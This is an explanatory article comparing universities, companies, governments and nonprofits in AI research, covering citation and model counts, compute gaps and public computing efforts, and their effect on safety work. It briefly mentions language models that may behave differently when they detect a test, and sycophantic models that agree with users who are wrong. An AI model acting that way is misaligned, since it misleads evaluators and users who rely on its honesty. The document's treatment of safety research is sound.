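# Academic and corporate contributions to open AI research, and their effect on safety work

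## Who does AI research and what open, safety and security mean

Universities, companies, governments and nonprofit laboratories all do research on artificial intelligence (AI). They work on many of the same problems and people move between them, but they differ in computing power, money, access to the most capable models, and freedom to publish. These differences greatly affect safety research, because a researcher studying how a model might cause harm usually needs access to that model. Universities led the field for decades, but companies now lead it, and a handful of them own the models that safety researchers most want to study.

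### Who takes part

A university career runs on papers. Hiring committees and grant-makers still judge researchers largely by publications and citations, and academics tend to treat code as a means to a publication, as Houssard explains in *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025). In a company the code itself earns standing for the engineer and money for the firm. Houssard compared about 9,000 papers with public code, drawn from four fields of AI, and found that academics and company researchers still work quite differently. Mixed teams chose questions closer to the companies' interests, and did better with both their papers and their code. (This doesn't show that company involvement improves research, since companies can pick which academics they work with.)

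Professors with tenure can publish a result that embarrasses a company, or their own university, without permission. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities' authority depends on this independence from political and commercial power. They also concede that pressure to publish and university rankings favour quantity over quality, so a slow audit of someone else's model may do little for a young researcher's career.

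Frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose models and make money from them. They decide result by result whether to publish. Publishing sometimes benefits them because contact with universities keeps them up to date with work done elsewhere. Many other companies do AI research without training a frontier model. They sell chips or cloud computing, or build products on other firms' models, and their reasons for sharing can be quite different. A chipmaker, for example, has little to lose by giving a model away, since whoever runs it needs chips.

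The US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for basic research, mostly at universities, and expects the people it funds to publish. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for work on particular military technologies, and its counterpart IARPA does the same for the intelligence agencies. University teams can publish much of their work for DARPA and IARPA, though a contract may require a review first and some projects are secret.

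Other government bodies test models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Cabinet Office, aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often provide testers with versions that have safeguards reduced or removed, which few academics see.

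These government bodies answer to ministers and officials, and have no product to sell and no need for citations. Secrecy rules, agreements with companies, and politics limit what they can publish. CAISI was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older name is still more familiar. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026), the center has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

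Nonprofit laboratories depend on donations and grants. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), in Seattle, trains language models and publishes nearly everything about them. EleutherAI, which began as an online group of volunteers, releases models and datasets for other researchers. METR measures how well AI models carry out long tasks without human help. Ai2 and EleutherAI can publish freely because they study their own models, but METR needs a company's consent to test an unreleased model, and the company may set conditions.

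Academic research can have corporate funding. The disclosures in Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* list Microsoft, IBM and the NSF among the funders of the MIT project that produced some of the best-known statistics on corporate influence in AI research. An author's affiliation is therefore only a rough guide to who has a stake in a paper.

### Safety and security

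AI safety research is work to prevent AI systems from causing harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals people intended), interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour from its internal computations), evaluation (testing what a model can do and tends to do) and robustness (keeping its behaviour reliable in unfamiliar conditions). AI security research is work to protect AI systems from attackers, who might tamper with the training data, manipulate the inputs or steal the model.

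Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. They define a system as safe if it avoids unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and as secure if it withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message that noise on the line may corrupt. She adds a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which Bob recomputes to see whether anything changed. An eavesdropper could do the same damage to the message as noise, but the checksum would not reveal it because the eavesdropper can compute a new one to match. To guard against this, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

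A system can be safe but not secure, or the reverse. Lin and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car that drives well until someone hacks it, and a medical system that keeps its records secure but gives biased results. A security failure can also cause a safety failure, since the hacked car may crash.

The distinction between safety and security is less clear when a person uses a working model to do harm. If someone downloads a model that has no safeguards and asks it for help with a weapon, the harm is intended, so it isn't an accident, but nobody has attacked the model either. Lin and colleagues give definitions that don't obviously cover this case. They note that the *International AI Safety Report* puts malicious use under safety, and some researchers also count resistance to adversarial inputs as safety. The number of "safety papers" can therefore vary a good deal with the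 definition, even for the same body of research, so a count means little unless the definition is given.

Governments have added another meaning of "security". In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. In the press release announcing the new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government cited chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. "Security" here means the security of the public, and the institute mostly studies harm done with AI, which falls under safety research in the sense above. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the institute's work wouldn't change.

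Using AI to secure other software is ordinary cybersecurity, whereas AI security research studies whether attackers could corrupt the AI itself. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes two British AI pilots that helped find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. Attackers can also use models to find flaws, so safety researchers test how good models are at this before release. Announcements often combine these kinds of work. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, from October 2026, covers a package with £120 million more for AISI, which tests models, and a separate investment in AI tools that look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites because AI models had uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used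 programming language.

### Open papers, open weights and fully open models

People use "open" for at least three degrees of sharing. Open publication means that anyone can read how a method works. The standard example is "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper in which researchers at Google Brain described the Transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and most other language models. Google's competitors built on the published idea.

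A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers set during training that determine what the model does. Meta's Llama 2 is an example. Outside researchers can run such a model, retrain it and examine its internal computations, none of which is possible through a chat window. But Meta didn't release Llama 2's training data, so researchers can't check whether the data included the questions in a test, or trace an odd behaviour back to the texts that caused it.

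A fully open model, such as Ai2's OLMo, comes with its weights, training data and training code. It usually also comes with checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the developer saved at intervals during training. Researchers can use checkpoints to find out when in training a behaviour appeared.

Chesterman and Loy complain that many models are open in name only, because firms release weights and code but withhold the training data or their evaluation tools. The complaint is fair for outsiders who want to reproduce or audit a model. It matters less for researchers who only need to study how the finished model behaves, as in a lot of safety research.

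### How companies took the lead

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argue in a 2023 *Science* article that industry came to dominate the ingredients of modern AI research (computing power, large datasets and skilled people) and then came to dominate the results. MIT IDE announced the article in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
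| New AI PhDs from North American universities who went to industry | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Share of the time that industry, alone or with universities, had the leading model on 20 benchmarks | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

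They also compared the number of parameters in image recognition models, as a proxy for computing power, which is harder to observe. They found that in 2021 the average industry model was 29 times bigger than the average academic one.

The rows measure industry's lead in different ways. The benchmark figures count joint work with universities as industry's, so the 91% includes results that companies did not achieve alone. Their Brookings follow-up shows a much steeper rise in the benchmark share, from 26% in 2013 to 90% in 2022, but it compares single years, while the figures in *Science* cover periods. The conference figures are the least skewed toward industry. In 2020 more than 60% of papers at the leading conferences still had no industry author, so universities had lost their lead in the biggest models well before they lost it in published research.

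The PhD figures cover new graduates, and the field as a whole moved into industry more slowly. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, which tracks 42,000 AI researchers through US employment records, reports that 68% of them worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001, before deep learning took off. The next section covers newer counts of models, papers and citations, including one cited by Chesterman and Loy in which industry produced 90% of notable models in 2024.

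This shift matters more in AI than it would in many other sciences, where universities would go on doing the basic research while companies turned it into products. Ahmed and his colleagues doubt that AI can divide the work this way. Whoever builds the largest AI systems also gets to shape the basic science. The Transformer, for example, was basic research from a company, and companies put it into products almost at once.

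### Why the split could matter for safety

Companies are in many ways the best placed to do safety research. They have the models, training records, usage logs, and the computers to run large experiments. Their staff can examine a model months before the public sees it, while outsiders often get only the finished product. Some abilities and faults also seem to appear only in large models, so a university team that can afford only a small one may be studying a system without the problem. On audits, the Brookings follow-up argues that academics can't work out why industry's systems give biased results without access to those systems or the means to build their own.

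The same companies lose money when a finding delays a release or frightens customers. This can distort the evidence even if nobody falsifies anything, because a company can decline to fund a study, or finish it and keep it internal. Chesterman and Loy see signs of pressure inside companies to cut back on work that might slow development.

The commercial stake doesn't always encourage silence, though, because a company suffers when its model helps criminals or fails its customers. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* quotes Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, on testing as a way to build trust and stay ahead of misuse. Companies will probably look harder for failures that customers would notice than for harms that affect other people or take years to show.

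Outside researchers may lack the access they need to test a system. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial face recognition systems had racial and gender biases. They needed only photographs and the outputs of systems that were already on sale. Finding out whether a language model behaves differently when it detects a test can require far more, possibly including access to its internal computations.

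Government testers can get access to the models and have nothing to sell, but they face pressures of their own. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of new models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside checks for mistakes. It recommends adding assessors from federally funded research centres, which don't depend on the developers' money.

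CAISI's independence is now in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, and AP's sources say White House officials have asked staff to report to them informally. Critics told AP that the centre might soften its findings in deference to the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring it more money and standing. Outsiders have little way of telling who is right while the centre's evaluations remain unpublished.

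## Counting each sector's share of models, papers and citations

Companies made more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, while universities wrote about two-thirds of the AI papers of 2024. Counting models shows who builds the systems that safety researchers want to study, counting papers shows who does most of the published research, and counting citations gives a rough idea of whose work other researchers use. Each sector's share also depends heavily on how the counter treats joint work by companies and universities, which is common among the most cited papers.

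### Notable models

Many statistics on who builds AI models come from a database run by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. Epoch's staff pick the notable models by hand, based on whether they advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or drew many citations. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) uses the database in its AI Index, a yearly statistical report. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the first version of this year's chapter on the subject, used Epoch's records as of 12 February. The revised chapter, in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), uses the records as of 22 April.

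| Notable models of 2025 | First version | Revised version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry | 87 | 93 |
| Industry and academia together | 5 | 5 |
| Academia | 1 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 95 | 102 |
| Industry's share | 91.6% | 91.2% |
| From the United States | 50 | 59 |
| From China | 30 | 35 |

Both versions are in circulation, so two people can correctly quote different national totals from the AI Index. Stanford HAI's web page for the chapter has the later figures. Together, the American and Chinese counts rose by 14, although the database gained only seven models for the year. A model counts for every country where one of its authors works, so some of the new models may have been counted twice. Epoch may also have filled in countries for models it already listed.

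The totals for earlier years also change. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 55 industry models for 2024, or 90.2% of the total, which implies 61 models in all. A year later, the Index's chart of release types showed 98 models for 2024. It is therefore risky to infer a trend from the number of models per year. In the first version of the 2026 chapter, that chart showed a small fall, from 98 models in 2024 to 95 in 2025. In the revised version, it shows a rise to 102, though the text still describes a decline.

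Industry's share has hardly changed through these revisions. The rule for counting joint work doesn't matter much here either. If universities got full credit for every model they built with a company, they would still have only seven of the 102. Tsinghua University contributed to four of the year's notable models and the University of Illinois to three, mostly through such partnerships. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba had 45 between them.

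Picking notable models by hand probably understates recent academic work. The 2025 edition found no notable model from academia alone in 2024, but Stanford HAI warned against taking the zero literally, because a paper that introduces an important architecture may take years to gather citations. A new model from a famous company gets noticed at once. Still, industry would lead the count unless a great many academic models had been overlooked.

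### All publications

The AI Index counts papers using OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work, and identifies papers about AI with an automatic classifier. It counted about 258,000 AI publications in English for 2024, or 40.9% of all computer science publications in the database. Academia produced 68.1% of those with a known affiliation, government institutions 12.4%, industry 11.5% and nonprofits 4.6%. In the United States, where most frontier companies are, industry's share was about a quarter.

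The condition "with a known affiliation" excludes many papers. In 2024, OpenAlex had no author country for 39.3% of AI publications, and Stanford HAI attributes the recent jump in that number to changes in the database's coverage. Country and sector both depend on knowing an author's institution, so a similar proportion of papers may be missing from the sector shares. If industry papers lack affiliations more or less often than academic papers, the shares are off by an unknown amount.

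These shares also aren't comparable with those in the previous edition, which gave academia 84.9% of publications in 2023, industry 7.1% and government 4.9%. Academia's share can't have fallen 17 percentage points in a year. In China, the government share rose from 7.0% to 25.1% between the two editions, which looks much more like a change in how the database labels institutions than a change in who does research.

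Industry's 11.5% is lower than its 38% share at leading conferences in 2020, but the conference figure counts every paper with a company co-author and covers only the venues where companies most like to publish. The 258,000 publications include journal articles on every branch of AI from universities worldwide. Few of them are relevant to frontier models, so the 68.1% is a poor guide to who is advancing the systems that worry safety researchers.

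### The hundred most cited papers

Each year the AI Index also lists the 100 most cited AI publications. Papers written only by company researchers fell from 19 of the top 100 in 2022 to six in 2024. The Index counts joint papers separately, so the drop might only mean that companies started writing their best papers with university researchers. The 2025 edition includes the data needed to check this for three of the years.

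| Authors of the 100 most cited papers | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Academia only | 34 | 27 | 42 |
| Industry only | 17 | 19 | 7 |
| Industry and academia | 31 | 35 | 25 |
| Other partnerships between sectors | 17 | 17 | 24 |

(The columns fall slightly short of 100 because a few papers fit none of these classes.)

A switch to joint work can't by itself explain the fall in company-only papers (second row), because joint papers (third row) fell too. Together, the two rows went from 54 papers in 2022 to 32 in 2023. The last row may include some company papers, such as those written with a government laboratory, but it's implausible that there are enough to cancel out the fall. At least 22 of that row's 24 papers in 2023 would need a company author, and no more than two of its 17 in 2022.

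There is less evidence for 2024 because the first version of the 2026 chapter repeats its chart of countries in place of the chart of sectors. The chapter does count each organisation's papers, including those with outside co-authors. Google contributed to 20 of the top papers in 2022, eight in 2023 and seven in 2024. Reclassification can't explain this drop, because papers moved into a joint class would still count for Google. Companies also contributed to more of the top 100 in 2024 than the headline count of six industry-only papers, since Google alone contributed to seven.

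So the fall is real, at least in this record, and nearly all of it happened between 2022 and 2023. HAI attributes it to many company laboratories now publishing less often or disclosing less. The table also undercuts the Index's claim that academia produces the most top-cited papers every year, because in 2022 joint papers by companies and universities outnumbered those by academia alone, 35 to 27.

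### Dividing credit for a joint paper

A study can divide credit for each joint paper among its authors' institutions rather than count joint papers as a separate category. Under this method, called fractional authorship, an institution with *a* of a paper's *n* authors gets *a/n* of the paper and *a/n* of its citations.

Suppose a paper has four authors and 200 citations. The first author works at Stanford, two work at OpenAI and one at the University of Toronto.

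| Rule | OpenAI | Stanford | Toronto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full credit to every institution | 1 paper, 200 citations | 1 paper, 200 citations | 1 paper, 200 citations |
| Fractional authorship | 0.5 papers, 100 citations | 0.25 papers, 50 citations | 0.25 papers, 50 citations |
| Credit to the first author's institution only | nothing | 1 paper, 200 citations | nothing |

The first rule counts one paper with 200 citations as three papers with 600 citations in total. Fractional authorship avoids this by splitting the paper evenly between the company and the two universities, but it gives someone who ran the whole project the same credit as someone who helped with one experiment. The last rule is meant to credit whoever led the work, but it leaves out everyone else, so OpenAI gets no credit even though it has two authors on the paper.

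### Citations to company and university papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies with six American universities using fractional authorship. The sample contains 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, collected mostly by searching OpenAlex for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer" in titles and abstracts. A peer-reviewed version with the same sample appeared in *IEEE Access* in 2026.

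| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, including DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| **All five companies** | **1,527** | **119,845** | **78** |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
| University of Washington | 433 | 13,010 | 30 |
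| MIT | 607 | 12,276 | 20 |
| UC Berkeley | 421 | 9,705 | 23 |
| New York University | 411 | 7,136 | 17 |
| **All six universities** | **3,578** | **78,858** | **22** |

The universities wrote more than twice as many papers as the companies, but the companies' papers collected about 50% more citations in total and about three and a half times as many per paper. The companies' lead in total citations depends on Google, because the other four companies have only about 50,000 citations, compared with the universities' 79,000. The companies' lead in citations per paper grows slightly without Google.

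Company papers might get more citations just because companies work on popular topics. Strauss and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The outcome was whether a paper was among the most cited 1%. They used the following equation, where *s* is the paper's topic (one of eight kinds of safety and reliability research, or none of them) and *g* is the type of institution, corporate or academic:

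logit Pr(top 1%) = β₀ + β*ₛ* + γ*g* + δ*ₛ,g*

The β*ₛ* term allows some topics to do better than others, the γ*g* term captures any general advantage of company papers, and the last term allows that advantage to vary by topic. With topic taken into account, the probability of reaching the top 1% was below 1–2% for academic papers and up to about 9% for company papers. Strauss and colleagues put this at a 4.5-fold increase in the odds.

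This is decent evidence that the broad choice of topic doesn't explain the companies' advantage, but it doesn't show that their research is better. The equation doesn't account for a paper's age, although older papers have had longer to collect citations, or for the fame of the company or its products. Researchers who use a company's model also tend to cite the paper that describes it. The top 1% of 9,439 papers is only about 94 papers, spread over many combinations of topic and institution, so some of the estimates must rest on very few papers.

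The sample has 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from universities and 383 from companies. Dividing the credit by fractional authorship reduces these counts to 438 and 255, which raises the companies' share from 33% to 37%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations for this research than any of the six universities, but only Google DeepMind also has more papers than any of them.

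A few choices behind these numbers deserve some suspicion:

- OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic at all, and generally omits work that exists only on a company's website. Strauss and colleagues added papers and research posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, but not from Meta's, so they probably underestimate Meta.
- Their data lack the citations of one OpenAI paper that has about 13,000 of them. All its authors worked at OpenAI, so including it would have raised the company's total by roughly three-quarters.
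- When an author listed several employers, the study gave the credit to one of the eleven institutions in the sample if it could. An academic with a part-time job at Google may therefore count as Google.
- They first flagged any paper that contained a word such as "evaluation", "control" or "risk", and then had a language model decide from the title and abstract whether it was really safety research. For 92 papers there was no abstract.
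- The preprint has a second set of fractional totals, 3,140 academic and 1,272 corporate papers, which doesn't match the one in the table. The ratio between the sectors is about the same in both.

The gap in OpenAlex also affects the AI Index, whose list of the 100 most cited papers relies on the same database. A company that starts posting its papers only on its own site, instead of in public archives, will seem to have stopped publishing. This could explain some of the fall after 2022, though Google's drop is probably too big to be explained by this alone.

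Citations are also a poor measure of originality. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that universities often establish basic ideas that companies then refine and apply. One of their examples, the transformer, came from Google, but the general point is reasonable. If a company turns an obscure academic idea into a widely used method, later papers may well cite the company.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

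*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) gives a broader count of safety research. The post describes a public tracker of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences. The tracker's team used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers the conferences accepted from 2019 onwards, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as being about AI safety.

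In 2019 there were nine such papers, 0.3% of the total. The share rose to 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024, and 8.3% in 2026, with 999 papers. The 2026 figures don't yet include NeurIPS. Its absence should affect the number of papers much more than the share, because safety's share is similar at all three conferences.

The tracker's definition of safety is narrower than that of Strauss and colleagues. It covers work on frontier models and misalignment, and puts ethics and fairness, and truthfulness and reliability, in separate classes. Strauss and colleagues count bias and reliability as part of safety, and look only at generative AI. By their definition, safety made up 12% of the universities' papers and 16% of the companies'. Both shares are well above the tracker's 4.2%, but we can infer almost nothing from this about whether the eleven institutions care more about safety than everyone else.

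The definition could also exaggerate the growth. A 2019 paper about fooling an image classifier probably doesn't look like research on frontier models, while a similar 2026 paper about a chatbot probably does. Some of the measured growth may therefore come from changes in what researchers study and how they describe it, as well as from changes in how many of them work on safety. The changes in topic and description seem unlikely to explain most of a 25-fold rise.

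To find out who wrote the papers, the team searched the full texts for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. The model also picked the organisation that seemed to have led each paper. By that measure, MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, led the most papers (48), followed by the Montreal research institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). When every affiliation is counted, Google DeepMind comes first with 107 papers, followed among companies by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51.

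Google DeepMind thus appears on 65 safety papers that it didn't lead. Its researchers may have supervised a student or contributed to a university project. Both rankings are valid, but the first leans towards nonprofits, because companies got credit only for papers they led, while MATS could get credit for a paper that mentioned it only in the acknowledgements. The team also admits that the model applied the criteria loosely to Mila, crediting it with some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored.

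The team found a link to these organisations in only about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers whose full text it could get. In 2026 the share was 16% (150 of 954), down from about a third for the earlier years combined. The post calls this a slight decline, which seems too mild. Even if the search missed 10% of affiliations, as the team estimates, more than four-fifths of the 2026 safety papers came from outside the listed organisations.

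Universities are probably now driving the growth of safety research, given how much of the published work in AI comes from them, but the tracker doesn't sort papers by sector. It counts anyone who isn't on the list as an outsider, which could include researchers at a company without a well-known safety team. It also leaves out workshop papers, preprints that never reached a conference, reports and blog posts. A good deal of safety research appears only in those forms, including much of what companies put on their own websites, so counting only conference papers understates how much work the established safety organisations do.

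## Computing power and staff

GPUs are the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. A typical academic researcher can use about four at a time, while a frontier company may run tens of thousands for months to train a single model. Academics can still do a lot of safety research by training small models or downloading ones that companies have already trained, but some questions require more computing power than they have. Many of the people who know how to run large experiments also leave universities for the companies that own the hardware.

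### The cost of training a model

A common estimate of the operations (additions and multiplications) that it takes to train a language model is:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model reads in training. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to predict the next token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

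Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. An Nvidia H100 GPU sustains roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so a university team with eight of them could do 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and finish in 37,500 seconds, or about 10 hours. The team could train the model overnight, change the data, and train it again the next night.

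A frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take the same eight GPUs about 5,000 years. A company would need about 145,000 of these GPUs to finish it in 100 days.

These figures use a realistic sustained speed. Estimates that use a chip's advertised speed can be badly wrong. For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) timed a few steps of training models on the kinds of hardware that universities own, then extrapolated. With default settings, training took about six times as long as the advertised speeds implied. Tuning the software then made it 4.3 times faster on average. They also tested Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model that EleutherAI originally trained in three days on 64 GPUs. Training it on four A100s, an older and slower Nvidia chip, would take 41 days with default settings and 18 days after tuning. Pythia takes far longer than the 10-hour example mainly because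 EleutherAI used about 300 billion tokens, 15 times as many.

### What academics have to work with

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) used the term "compute divide" for the gap in computing power between large companies and less prestigious universities. They studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. Large technology companies and the world's top 50 universities, they found, had increased their presence at the main AI conferences since deep learning took off in 2012, so the divide also separates rich universities from poor ones.

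*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that academic laboratories made about 65% of large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. It counted a model as large if it was in the top quarter of its contemporaries by training compute. It also found that, in 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, teams with company authors reported hardware setups five times as powerful as those of other teams.

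In April 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions about their hardware. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget to rent more in the cloud. For 41%, the university's cluster couldn't combine several machines for one job. Some waited two or three days for a GPU to become free. Only 17% trained models from scratch, all with under a billion parameters. The team recruited this small sample through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so the percentages are rough.

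Larger studies of published papers have found similar results. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found that the median accepted paper on large general-purpose models in 2022–2024 used four GPUs. The mean was 46, because a few papers used very large clusters. Only studies of pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, used significantly more GPUs than other work.

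*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent measurements, from 13,921 papers at the main conferences on language processing. The peak speed of the median paper's hardware rose from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, equal to four A100s. Most of the increase came from newer chips and from more papers using three to eight GPUs. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that reported a GPU count used nine or more.

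That is about a 14-fold increase in five years. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the training compute of notable models doubled roughly every five months over the same period. That works out to about a 4,000-fold increase. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first measures the speed of the hardware and the second measures the total work done on it, but the gap is far too big for this to explain.

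All these figures depend on what authors choose to report. Only 38.5% of the language-processing papers gave both the GPU model and the number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues also asked authors directly, and in 46% of the 140 papers they could check, the authors had used more GPUs than they reported. Some hadn't counted experiments that didn't appear in the final version.

Papers that use more powerful hardware don't seem to be much more influential. Chen, Bao and colleagues found that in 2020–2023, the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84–90% of the total capability they measured, but only 27–32% of the citations. After they adjusted for factors such as topic and year, a tenfold increase in hardware capability was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank.

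*Resource Democratization*, a survey of more than 500 AI researchers published in 2024, found that they were more concerned about talent and data than about computing power, with little difference between academia and industry. The survey team told AIhub that academics with little computing power had probably settled into subfields that don't need much of it. The citation figures have the same weakness, since they leave out projects that nobody attempted for lack of GPUs, so neither result tells us much about the questions that academics have given up on.

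### Safety research at different scales

Some safety experiments require training a frontier model more than once. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether removing texts about dangerous pathogens from the training data keeps a frontier model from learning to help with biological weapons. The cleanest test is to train two models, one with the texts and one without. Using small models would be cheaper but wouldn't answer the question, since a small model could fail to help simply because it's bad at biology.

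Other failures may appear only when a capable model works on its own for days. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) points out that researchers may need many long runs to observe such a failure reliably. An outside group would have to wait for the model's release before paying to use it, and repeating days of work hundreds of times is expensive.

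Much interpretability work is far cheaper than training a model, because researchers can download an open-weight model that someone else has paid to train. A few GPUs are then enough to look for the pattern in the model's internal computations that controls whether it refuses a request, and to edit that pattern to see whether the model becomes harder to trick.

Testing a new training method can also take little computing power. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried to make a model with 2 billion parameters less sycophantic, meaning less likely to agree with users who are wrong. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one GPU.

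Results from small models may not hold for large ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied their best methods to models up to 4.7 times larger than their original 2-billion-parameter models, and the improvements held. This is encouraging, but even the larger models are very small by frontier standards.

Academics who use downloaded models depend on companies to release them. Google's language model BERT was an early case. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to about 3% of the conference's papers.

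### Public computing

The main American remedy is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computers, data and models from government and companies. It started as a pilot in January 2024, with Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI among its partners. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reported that the NSF is now making the resource permanent. The NSF says the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects.

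In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead. According to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026), the centre will coordinate the organisations that supply computing, build a single website for applications, and train users. These tasks don't add GPUs, and even the whole award would buy fewer than 1,200 H100s at the 2024 prices that Khandelwal and colleagues quote.

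The NAIRR pilot's computing capacity was equivalent to roughly 5,000 H100s. It reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, so if they had all used it at once, each would have had the equivalent of five or six H100s. In *Three ways the US could help universities compete with tech companies* (MIT Technology Review, 2024), Ylli Bajraktari, Tom Mitchell and Daniela Rus had warned that even a fully funded NAIRR would spread its resources thin, and mentioned the option of concentrating on a few projects. Besiroglu and colleagues would give priority to work that companies are likely to neglect, such as interpretability, safety and security.

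Free access doesn't guarantee equal use. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at America's most research-intensive universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on shared national resources between 2014 and 2023. The NSF's current award for ACCESS, the older programme that allocates time on these computers, ends in 2027.

California plans a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but it has no computers yet. California Legislature's *CA SB53*, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, calls for a consortium to plan the cluster and report by 1 January 2027. The report must cover costs, possible sources of funding and rules for use, according to the text of the statute on the legal site Counsel Stack. But according to an analysis for the California Legislature, the consortium will be formed only once the legislature funds it, which it doesn't appear to have done. In August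 2026 the entry in the state's register, State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, still showed no report. *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (Echelman, 2026) describes how some Californian colleges are building data centres to offer alternatives to products such as ChatGPT, which is a different purpose from training models for research.

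Khandelwal and colleagues reported in 2024 that Swiss universities would soon share 10,000 H100s through the Swiss AI Initiative. That is twice the capacity of the NAIRR pilot in the United States, though Switzerland has far fewer researchers.

| Hardware | GPUs | Time for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well-equipped university team | 8 | 5,000 years |
| NAIRR pilot | about 5,000 | 8 years |
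| Swiss AI Initiative | 10,000 | 4 years |
| CalCompute | none yet | |

The times assume that every GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and that nobody else uses the machine. Even the Swiss machine can't produce a frontier model, but it could train far larger models than a single laboratory could. This would help researchers study how a fault changes as models grow.

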